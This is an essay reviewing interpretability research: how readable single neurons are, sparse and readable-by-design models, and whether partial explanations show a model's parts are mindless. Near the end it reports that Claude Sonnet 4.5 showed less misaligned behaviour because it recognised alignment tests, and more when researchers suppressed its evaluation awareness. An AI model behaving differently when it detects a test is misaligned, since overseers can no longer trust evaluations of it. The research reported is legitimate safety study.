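If $g$ is 3 and $u$ is 2, the activation is 5.7. If $u$ is −2, the activation is −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream instead of adding it. The two signs can serve different functions, so Cammarata treats them as separate poles. When $g$ is −3, the first factor is only −0.14, so the neuron has little effect on the stream for either value of $u$.

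Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. This is a large change from 2023, when Anthropic gave the median neuron of a small one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

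Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so the unexplained 2 to 4% would be some 65,000 to 130,000 poles with no known function.

The percentages also depend on what the auditors count as one job. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The auditors have to decide how weak a response can be before it no longer counts, and whether steam engines and the Titanic belong to the same job. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against treating the percentages as precise. In the small samples Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons had no arbitrary mixtures among their strong activations.

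Some of a neuron's responses seem unrelated because the tools used to study it are imperfect. Several of the Titanic neuron's odd responses occurred where the next word was "boat", which the audit missed because it covered only the preceding text. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name, so a reader would probably conclude that the neuron had two unrelated functions.

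Looking at the output makes that neuron much easier to understand. But it doesn't explain how the neuron recognises two such different contexts, which Dennett's standard requires. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still interpret them, though no single neuron held the fact.

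### Three tests on a model with many experts

In November 2026, Goodfire published a more careful study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata). It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. One additional expert, the shared expert, is always on.

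Tigges and colleagues first measured how many neurons the model needs to process a token. On each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero. This left 320 of 4,096 neurons active in each layer and raised the model's next-token loss by 2.9%.

If the normal loss is 2, a rise of 2.9% is 0.058, which means the model typically gives the right token about 6% less probability. If doubling the training compute lowers the loss by about 3.5%, roughly what early measurements on language models found, this rise is like training with a little over half the compute. That is still far better than the result for GPT-4, where using an SAE's reconstructions was like training with a tenth of the compute. But the two experiments removed different things. The SAE had to reproduce the whole residual stream, whereas Tigges and colleagues left the attention layers and the shared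 expert alone and kept the exact activations of the remaining neurons.

An average loss can also hide damage to particular abilities. One part of the study is about restoring the model's reasoning by putting back "double-negative" activations, presumably those where $g$ and $u$ are both negative. These are usually weak, so a rule that keeps only strong activations would remove most of them. The need to restore them suggests that some weak activations matter more for reasoning than one would expect from the 2.9%.

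The team then examined how many functions each neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons activated it and which later ones used its output, and grouped its activations into "modes" according to these connections. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. This is a better test than checking whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike, because it depends on how the network uses the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

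Finally, AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a description of it in English. In one of several tests of these descriptions, a language model read a description and judged whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

A description can pass this test fairly easily when the comparison passages are random. If a neuron responds to Colorado, even the vague description "places in the United States" would separate most passages about Colorado from random ones, but it would not separate them from passages about Utah. A description can also pass while omitting something the neuron responds to only rarely. Tigges and colleagues found a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and leaving tornadoes out of its description would barely change the score on a test made up mostly of passages about Colorado.

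For neurons that are rarely active, 95% accuracy can also mean that most predictions of activity are wrong. Take a neuron that is active in one passage out of 1,000, and suppose the judge is right 95% of the time on both active and inactive passages. In a million passages, it would correctly identify 950 of the 1,000 active ones. It would also wrongly pick out 49,950 inactive ones, so fewer than 2% of its positive answers would be correct. (If nearly all its mistakes were missed activations, there would be far fewer false alarms. The single figure of 95% fits either case.)

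Another test is closer to the question of whether a description captures what a neuron does for the model. The team removed a neuron and measured the damage. They then had a language model guess the neuron's strong activations token by token from the description, and put the guesses in place of the real ones. The score was the share of the damage that this repaired, out of the most that it could have repaired:

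$$\frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{guessed}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{ceiling}}}$$

Here each $L$ is a loss. On average the descriptions scored 73%. For example, suppose the normal loss is 2.000, removing the neuron raises it to 2.010, the best possible repair would lower it to 2.002, and the guesses lower it to 2.00416. The guesses then repair 0.00584 out of a possible 0.008, which is 73%. They repair only 58% of the total damage, because the score leaves out the 0.002 that even the best possible repair wouldn't fix.

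The missing 27% corresponds to an SAE's reconstruction error. The neurons add up to the MLP's output exactly, but their English descriptions do not, and people understand the model only through the descriptions. The test also covers one neuron at a time and keeps the real activations of all the others. If descriptions replaced every neuron at once, the errors could build up, as they do when transcoders replace every MLP.

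The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is hard without knowing what the neuron responds to most, but their success shows little about what else might activate it.

### Larger models use more neurons on each token

All the sparsity figures in the Goodfire paper come from one model. A study by inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed to stay within that limit, instead of fixing the number of neurons.

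| Family (ordinary, non-expert models) | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, about 1.3 million compared with 37,000, so the number needed per token still rose about twentyfold. At ten seconds per description, a person would need more than a month without sleep to read about all the neurons the largest model needs for one token.

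The study's title claims more than these results show. The results show that a larger model has more to read, but each of the 286,000 neurons could still have a single clear job. They also cover everything the model does on a token, much of which is irrelevant to any given question. The Transluce circuits were small because they had to account for only one choice, such as which verb form comes next.

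The study raises two other doubts about Goodfire's figures. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts, but they also kept every neuron in the shared expert, which brought the total to about 18% of the model's active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the permitted loss.

The other doubt is whether an expert's neurons are as specialised as they look. Suppose a router sends only chemistry terms to one expert. Any neuron in that expert will seem to specialise in chemistry, because researchers never see how it responds to other text. For two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with groups made by a standard sorting algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. Much of the selectivity therefore came from grouping the tokens.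 The study didn't include this check for Goodfire's model, where the router's choice depends much less on which token it is. Finding a specialised neuron is still useful when the router causes part of its selectivity, but researchers then have to explain how the router recognises chemistry.

A labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% is still to come. For now, that figure rests on Goodfire's own audit.

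### Hilton's 0.01% and other replies

Goodfire sells interpretability tools and services, so it benefits if people believe that networks are readable. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about OpenAI buying or partnering with Goodfire. Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to want independent checks, which anyone can run because the Qwen models are open.

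There is disagreement over how much researchers understand in total. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, Jacob Hilton estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models, and he thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. The coverage includes no calculation, so the figure is probably best taken as an expert's rough impression.

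Hilton's estimate and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because a neuron can be described without being fully explained. A neuron in Qwen3-32B has about 15,000 weights, two-thirds of which determine when it is active. A description such as "responds to Colorado" covers what those weights achieve, but not how they do it or how the neuron works with others to answer a question. Hilton's employer, the Alignment Research Center, looks for explanations precise enough to estimate a network's behaviour mathematically, and by that standard a list of described neurons would explain very little.

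Chris Potts of Stanford University thought that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Potts does defend the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, arguing against people who think neural networks can never be understood and pointing out that these networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Potts's criticism of the essay seems fair for its broader claims about language models, which Cammarata also calls a working hypothesis. It applies less well to the experiments by Tigges and colleagues, which came out a few weeks after Potts's remark.

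Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture. According to the *International Business Times*' summary of his objection, the essay stretches the word "readable" too far. His team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving practical safety problems directly, as described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Someone who takes that view can accept that most neurons have a clear function and still doubt that describing them all is a good use of researchers' time.

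There is now some evidence that neurons are modestly useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activated them and what they contributed to the output, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods and required no additional training. They also helped to show that most of the methods tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide it instead. These results are better than those SAEs had in Google DeepMind's tests on harmful prompts.

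*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), by the LessWrong user testingthewaters, argues that a description that works on ordinary text may fail in unfamiliar situations. People want interpretability largely because models can behave unexpectedly in those situations. Goodfire's accuracy figures are averages, so rare cases hardly affect them. It is also unknown whether the methods work on the leading labs' private architectures, though testingthewaters expects at least some methods to carry over.

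In an interview with MIT Technology Review, Cammarata agreed that some people had taken the claims too far and that the work was not a full solution. Cammarata also said it was an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. If models often store information in patterns across many neurons, describing each neuron separately could miss it.

### Models trained to be readable

A developer could avoid some of these problems by training a model whose parts are easy to understand. In November 2025, an OpenAI team led by Leo Gao did this by setting most of a transformer's weights to zero during training. A neuron in an ordinary transformer takes input from every number in the residual stream, but a neuron in a weight-sparse transformer has so few connections that a person can follow them all.

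One of these models, trained on computer code, has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In an early layer, one neuron detects any quotation mark and another shows whether the mark is single or double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the current position, where that signal determines which mark the model writes. These steps are as simple as those in the invented network that completed "Vela" with "Kost", but training produced them.

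*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) quotes an estimate by Gao's team that weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao's team also had trouble keeping larger models readable. Their circuits explain small models that have no use outside this research, and an ordinary model may match quotation marks in some other way.

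Restricting the activations takes less compute. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the highest activations can contribute on any token. To measure how readable the neurons were, the team had a language model describe 100 of them and use each description to identify which of 20 other passages activated the neuron. Half of the passages did.

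| Model | Neurons per layer | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, smallest | 256 | 56.5% |
| Ordinary, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 60.5% |
| Ordinary, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 66.7% |
| Sparse, eight neurons active | 8,192 | 86.6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the neurons of the ordinary models were barely readable by this test. This is some evidence against Cammarata's claim that a network with little room simply uses broader concepts, since a broad concept should still be possible to describe. But the team used GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old language model, to write the descriptions and make the decisions, and Cammarata blames much of the earlier pessimism on weak tools. Running Goodfire's agents on these small models would help show whether the tools were the problem.

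The sparse model needs eight times as many neurons per layer as the ordinary one with the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models of different widths and levels of sparsity, and found that the loss was close to

$$L = 1.696 \times M^{-0.038} \times K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons per layer divided by the 256 dimensions of the residual stream, and $K$ is the number allowed to be active. Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. If this held for large models, readable neurons would be fairly affordable, but the formula comes from tiny models and simple stories.

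The circuits are small too. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98, and 11 neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of that. Some respond to words such as "for" and "something", one responds to hunger, and later ones make "eat" more likely. Reversing the hunger neuron's activity and making it five times as strong made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. Of 15 other prompts, 14 had circuits that reached 95% with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12. But when the team removed the 11 neurons from the full model, "eat" kept a fifth of its original probability, so the model has at least one other way to produce it.

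Researchers can also use the model to test other tools, because they know exactly which vectors its neurons add. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one of its layers, giving each the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. The closest transcoder feature had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with a neuron's true output vector, compared with 0.47 for the closest SAE feature. This is a point in favour of attribution graphs, which use transcoders. But even with this help, the transcoder's directions were typically about 45 degrees from the true ones.

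The team also trained an ordinary, narrower MLP to imitate the sparse one. Each neuron in the narrow MLP combined about 150 of the sparse neurons. Superposition can therefore arise when a layer has too few neurons for what it has to compute. However, this layer was trained to copy a sparse one, which an ordinary network may never have to do.

Mack and colleagues scaled further, to 1.3 billion parameters. Before each MLP, their ParityTransformer converts the residual stream into a small number of features from a large fixed dictionary. The MLP receives only those features, so it can't use anything they leave out. An SAE does something similar to a model that has already been trained, but that model's MLP still uses whatever the SAE misses.

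Storing a dictionary of this size at every layer would normally take too much memory, so Mack and colleagues calculate each feature's direction from its number instead. Each entry of the direction depends on a particular set of digits in the feature's number, written in binary. The entry is positive if those digits include an even number of ones and negative if they include an odd number. Feature 5, for example, is 101 in binary, so an entry that depends on the first and last digits is positive, and an entry that depends only on the first digit is negative. They chose the sets of digits so that any two directions are almost perpendicular. With 2,048 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two directions is never more than about 0.045.

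The features' directions are arbitrary, but the features gain meaning during training as the rest of the network learns around them. They did at least as well as SAE features at matching known concepts, and better when researchers used them to change the model's behaviour. The large version needed 20 billion training tokens to reach roughly the loss an ordinary model reached with 3 billion. Altogether, Mack and colleagues estimate that it costs 8 to 14 times as much to train as an ordinary model of similar ability. That is much less than for weight-sparse models, but still a lot for any company that spends heavily on training.

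### Breaking up the weights

Some researchers have begun to divide up the weights of existing models, since spending fourteen times as much on training would not help anyone understand them. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced one such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. It writes a network's weights as a sum of components and trains the components to meet three conditions. They must add up to the original weights, the network must need only a few of them on any one input, and each must be as simple as possible.

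Suppose a tiny layer turns countries into capitals. It represents France as (0.6, 0.8) and Italy as (0.8, −0.6), and has to output (0.8, 0.6) for Paris and (0.6, −0.8) for Rome. One matrix does both, and it is the sum of two simpler ones:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.96 & 0.28 \\ -0.28 & 0.96 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.48 & 0.64 \\ 0.36 & 0.48 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.48 & -0.36 \\ -0.64 & 0.48 \end{pmatrix}$$

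No single number in the original matrix is specific to France or Italy, but each component is. The first maps France to Paris and Italy to (0, 0), while the second maps Italy to Rome and France to (0, 0). A researcher can therefore delete the second component on an input about France without changing the answer. The original matrix could be split in many other ways, but this split stands out because the layer receives either France or Italy, never a blend.

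An SAE trained on this layer's output might find directions for Paris and Rome. The components show more, because each contains the rule that links a country to its capital. Together they add up to the original weights with nothing left out, but researchers introduce an approximation when they decide which components are unnecessary for a given input.

In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey published stochastic parameter decomposition, a version that tests this decision more severely. It estimates how much each component matters for each input. Training then repeatedly shrinks the components it rates unimportant by random amounts and penalises any change in the network's output. A component that only seems unimportant because another cancels it will usually fail this test, since the two will rarely shrink by the same amount.

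The 2025 experiments used toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew, and the methods recovered most of those mechanisms. A language model is much harder because nobody can check the components against a known answer. The method also has to learn the components for every weight matrix and estimate their importance on every input. Someone would still have to work out what each component does, as Goodfire's agents do for neurons.

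## Whether a partial explanation shows that the rest is mindless

Researchers have used several measures of how much of a language model they can explain, and each main result is a share of a different quantity.

| Result | What it is a share of | Model | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 65% | Variance of the activations at one layer | Claude 3 Sonnet | Templeton and colleagues |
| 98.2% | Loss that zeroing one layer adds and an SAE avoids | GPT-4 | Gao and colleagues |
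| 10% | Training compute that the model with that SAE is worth | GPT-4 | Gao and colleagues |
| About 25% | Prompts whose graphs gave satisfying insight | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Lindsey and colleagues |
| 61% | Weighted paths that avoid error nodes, on one prompt | 18-layer research model | Ameisen and colleagues |
| 87% | Logit difference on one task, with all the MLPs left in place | GPT-2 small | Wang and colleagues |
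| About 90% | Neuron poles with one main job | Qwen3-32B | Cammarata |
| 73% | Repairable damage that a neuron's description repairs | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Tigges and colleagues |

Nobody could average or multiply these figures into a single percentage even if they came from one model instead of seven, because they measure shares of different things. For example, a model might only complete stock phrases and do sums, with the phrases taking up 99% of its tokens and 20% of its neurons, and the sums taking up the rest. A team that had fully explained the phrases could truthfully report that it had explained 99% of the tokens, half of the abilities or 20% of the neurons.

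The two GPT-4 figures describe the same SAE. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, blames some of the confusion on researchers who report loss on a linear scale. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. If doubling training compute lowers the loss by about 3.5%, undoing the first rise takes about 270 times as much compute, and undoing the second takes about 8 times as much. Bushnaq adds that an SAE could capture only a tenth of a model's features and still raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit.

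Answering the old question about inner minds requires another percentage, the share of a model's abilities that researchers have broken down into parts that need no intelligence. Nobody has a list of a model's abilities from which to calculate it. Researchers also disagree about what to count inside the model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call a feature: a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an entry in a learned dictionary, and a node in a circuit.

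### From a sample to the whole

Someone who thinks the whole model is mindless can do without a total and argue from the cases that researchers have explained.

1. Researchers have broken down the abilities they studied into mindless parts.
2. Those abilities are a fair sample of what the model can do.
3. The unexplained remainder is not different in kind.
4. So the whole model breaks down into mindless parts.

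Unlike the argument from arithmetic, this one depends on evidence, and at best it makes its conclusion probable. How probable depends partly on the sample size. If one ability in ten could not be broken down, the chance that 30 abilities picked at random would all break down is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%, so 30 successes would be good evidence against that possibility. But if the figure were one in a hundred, the chance would be 74%, and 30 successes would be only weak evidence against it. A conclusion about every part therefore needs a very large sample, or a good reason to think that the parts are all much alike.

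The claim that the unexplained remainder is also mindless needs a separate premise, because the remainder includes both abilities that nobody has studied and the errors and gaps inside explanations that researchers count as successes.

### What the successes explain

Researchers have broken down a few abilities nearly completely. A person can follow every connection in the circuit that closes quotation marks in OpenAI's weight-sparse model. More often, the explanation still uses a mental label for some part of the computation that it hasn't broken down, as with the "correct answer" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small.

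*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a successful experiment can still leave much unexplained. An activation may contain information that the model never uses. Changing a part may show that it matters without showing what operation it performs. Researchers may know what several parts do but not how those parts depend on one another.

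Hu and colleagues take their warnings from neuroscience. When researchers briefly silenced one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing broke down at once. When they destroyed the region permanently, the singing got worse but later recovered. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits downstream, so it didn't reliably show what the region itself did. In mice, researchers studied a region that prepares movements and is present on both sides of the brain. When they silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it did not. It took both experiments to show that each side could maintain the plan for a movement and restore it in the other.

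By this standard, replacing the Texas units in Claude 3.5 Haiku with California ones shows that the Texas units matter to the answer. The attribution graph also traces which features affect which others. It doesn't explain how the model computed its attention patterns, so even this well-known success breaks the computation down only partially.

In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, the philosopher Grindrod (2026) raises a different doubt, about whether features are basic parts at all. An SAE adds up features to reconstruct an activation, but the activation's meaning may not be built from those features. Grindrod compares this to printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten strips. Many strips would be identical, and someone could rebuild many words from them, but the strips would not be parts of the words' meanings.

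Grindrod also looks at what the features represent. In the phrase "growing grim" from *Moby-Dick*, a small model's dictionary has four noticeable features on "growing". One is for forms of the word "grow", one for words ending in "-ing", one roughly for the first person and the passage of time, and one for verbs to do with the body. The "grow" feature accounts for most of the word's representation, so the dictionary has mostly renamed the word's meaning rather than dividing it into parts. Larger dictionaries can make this worse by replacing separate features for "blue" and "square" with a single feature for blue squares, because one active feature is sparser than two.

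Grindrod prefers holism, the view that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view, since they place words with similar meanings close together, and features would belong to the same network of relations. If so, a feature labelled "Texas" has that meaning only because of how it relates to everything else, and an explanation of how the model represents Texas would have to include those relations. Including them would make the explanation longer but wouldn't make the parts more intelligent, because the relations are distances between vectors, which anyone can calculate.

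### Where an explanation may stop

Philosophers of science have thought about how mechanistic explanations end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, their work on mechanisms came together in the 1990s, when some of them stopped asking how one theory reduces to another and began asking how scientists discover mechanisms. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes how researchers in both interpretability and the life sciences divide a phenomenon into simpler functions, then look for the part of the system that carries out each one.

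In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argued that descriptions of mechanisms "bottom out" in parts that a particular field accepts as basic. A neuroscientist explaining how a nerve cell fires can stop at the channels that let charged particles through its membrane, though a chemist may want to know how those channels work.

Interpretability researchers stop in different places too. Anthropic's team could stop at features because features were enough to predict and change the model's answers. To discharge a homunculus, an explanation has to reach mindless parts, even if a field is satisfied with less. A Texas feature counts as a mindless part once someone has shown which inputs add up to activate it. If researchers know only its label, they may have explained enough for their field, but not enough for Dennett's argument.

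Craver later contrasted complete explanations with mechanism sketches, which have gaps. Some gaps are openly marked as unknown. Others are hidden by what Craver calls filler terms, such as "encode", "process" and "represent", which name an activity without describing how it works. People can forget that these words are placeholders and wrongly believe they understand the mechanism.

An error node leaves a gap. *Evaluating Explanations* adopts a definition that requires a mechanistic explanation to identify a continuous chain of causes, and an error node interrupts that chain. But it isn't much like a filler term, because nobody is likely to mistake it for an explanation. Researchers label it as an error, know its exact value, and have the weights that produced it.

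The filler terms in an attribution graph are the names people give to its features. "Correct answer" sounds like part of an explanation, but it names the ability that needs explaining. Frozen attention is even more misleading, because a graph such as the one for "Aunt Sally" has no mark where the explanation is missing.

### A sample that researchers chose

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, finds that the field's evidence is strongest for well-scoped phenomena, such as induction heads and the circuit for choosing between two names. Researchers chose these tasks because they looked manageable, so they are not a fair sample, which would also include tasks that looked hopeless.

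Publication narrows the sample further. Lindsey and colleagues mostly presented cases from the quarter of their prompts on which their method worked, though *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) puts the figure at about 35%. If researchers publish only the cases that break down neatly, readers can't tell from them how many others don't. The missing cases probably include abilities that depend on where attention heads attend, since holding attention fixed made many graphs useless.

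Existing explanations also cover little of the behaviour that people now care about most. Nanda and colleagues write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act as agents in complex environments and reason at length. The detailed successes are mostly explanations of how a model predicts a single word after a short prompt, which is a very small part of what happens when a model works for hours.

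There is some direct evidence that explanations don't carry over well to new data or task formats. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) describes a 2021 study of BERT, an earlier language model. The researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that activated a neuron most, but the pattern vanished when they used sentences from another dataset. In a 2023 project, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, did one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, the parts they had found did worse, so other parts must have been involved.

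Goodfire's work on neurons draws on a broader sample because it starts from the model's parts rather than from tasks that looked promising. But it explains each part less fully, since a description of what activates a neuron doesn't show how the neuron contributes to an ability.

Even a large collection of good local explanations might not explain the whole model. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) warns that if researchers divide a model into parts that don't compose properly, their descriptions can be correct locally but uninformative about the whole. A mathematician commenting on another essay wondered whether researchers might explain a model on each small region of its data without ever finding one explanation that covers all the regions. Similarly, a flat map can be accurate for any one town even though no flat map is accurate for the whole Earth.

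A patchwork of partial explanations would be enough to settle whether the model's parts are mindless if it covered everything the model does and explained how the model switches between the patches. Without an explanation of the switching, the part that recognises which situation the model is in would be an unexplained homunculus. Current research is not close to meeting either condition.

### What the remainder could hide

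Some evidence suggests that the unexplained part consists of the same kind of features as the explained part. Training an SAE further on physics text recovered ordinary features that a general SAE had missed. Nanda and colleagues observe that larger SAEs have new features for concepts that were previously in the error, so the error can't just be interference between features the SAE already has. Some of the unexplained part may be the SAE's own mistakes, which correspond to nothing in the model.

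Other evidence points the opposite way. In the middle layers, part of the error barely shrinks as dictionaries grow, and removing the errors from the residual stream severely disrupts the model. These measurements are mostly averages, so a rare mechanism would hardly affect them.

Much of this fits a picture from Nanda and colleagues, in which networks have some legible structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb, which also matter for performance. In this picture, interpretability has succeeded with the structure but made little progress on the rules of thumb.

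If they are right, the premise that the remainder is not different in kind is false, because the remainder would be a mess with no short description. The remainder could still be mindless. A homunculus would need enough organisation to recognise things and decide what to do about them, and a heap of small, unconnected rules would have very little.

Researchers usually assume that they will find more order than this. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists among the field's informal working assumptions the idea that a network's circuits together carry out algorithms that people can understand at some level. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which introduces a newer way of dividing up a network's weights, remarks in a footnote that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist in non-toy networks.

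It would be equally mistaken to treat the size of the unexplained remainder in Claude or GPT-4 as evidence that something in it understands, because SAEs can leave a large remainder even where there is certainly no mind. They left about 29% of the variance unexplained in artificial activations that Korznikov and colleagues made from random directions.

Someone who suspects that the unexplained computation includes something that understands needs a different kind of evidence. That evidence might be a set of parts that many unrelated abilities depend on, that responds sensibly to new situations, and that researchers repeatedly fail to break down into simpler steps. Nobody has reported such a set, but nobody has had tools that would reliably detect one, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence against it.

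### Promissory materialism

People who believe that researchers will one day explain the rest are making a promise. Karl Popper criticised a similar promise about human minds in *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), which he wrote with the neuroscientist John Eccles, and called it promissory materialism. Its supporters admitted that they could not yet explain the mind in physical terms but were sure that brain research would eventually do so. Popper objected that a prophecy about future science is not an argument.

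The promise about transformers is better supported, because researchers have every weight, know every operation, and can rerun a prompt with any number changed to see what happens. Neuroscientists had no such access to a human brain in 1977, and they still don't.

People are still promising an understandable account of the levels between the arithmetic and the abilities. Popper's objection does apply to that promise. Knowing the bottom level guarantees that some true account exists, but it might be too long for anyone to find or read.

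Researchers can at least test whether they have kept the promise, using methods such as causal scrubbing. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay, a researcher on OpenAI's interpretability team reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest such tests they could think of. The researcher takes this as a sign that the field can measure progress, since it has plenty of room to improve. The scores also show how little of the promise researchers had kept by then.

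Full transparency might still not settle whether a model has experiences, for the reason Block gave. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that the opacity of AI systems makes it harder to judge whether they are sentient. That can be true even if full transparency would leave the question open.

### Whether researchers will keep the promise

Hendrycks and Hiscott think they won't. They regard language models as complex systems, like the weather, in which countless weak interactions produce behaviour that no single component has. Meteorologists don't track individual molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise start from patterns across many neurons. They also doubt that anyone could reduce terabytes of weights to a paragraph a person can grasp. If that were possible, they argue, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model.

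This is a good argument against a one-paragraph explanation, but discharging a homunculus instead requires many explanations, each short enough to follow. If 200 characters were enough to describe each of Qwen3-32B's 1.6 million neurons, the descriptions would take up about 320 megabytes, compared with 64 gigabytes for the weights at two bytes each. Nobody could remember all the descriptions, but people could look up the ones they needed.

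A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued that a person who looks up an answer about one part of a model can be certain of it only after showing that no hidden structure elsewhere overturns it. Backup heads make this a problem in practice as well as in theory.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that any summary of a model leaves out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that people trying to explain something look for general patterns and may overlook exceptions. Inferring that a whole model is mindless from a sample of its parts has the same problem, because rare mechanisms are the ones a sample is most likely to miss.

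Their comparison with the weather, however, doesn't help anyone who suspects a hidden mind. People don't think a storm might have a mind just because nobody has traced it molecule by molecule. One reason is that physicists have a theory that explains temperature and pressure in terms of molecules. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a transformer's weights produce its abilities, so researchers can't yet dismiss the unexplained details of a model as confidently.

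Nanda's team at Google DeepMind came to share part of this view in December 2025, after disappointing progress in ambitious reverse-engineering, both its own and other people's. Besides superposition and self-repair, Nanda and colleagues mention that they see no sign that the error in learned dictionaries will go away or that models trained to be readable will become cheap enough for leading labs. They answer the question of whether they are just giving up with "Maybe? In a strictly technical sense yes". But they can't rule out that the ambitious approach would work with more time, and they want it to continue as one bet among several.

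They argue that practical work can succeed without a full explanation. In Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better. The team got this useful result without explaining the model's ability to recognise a test in terms of simpler parts.

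Nanda had already lowered his aims by July 2025, when he recorded a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin. In Wiblin's summary, detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, should help people manage, if imperfectly, when they combine it with other methods. They would still miss almost a fifth of the concepts in use. That may be good enough for a safety monitor, but it isn't enough to show that no part of the model understands anything.

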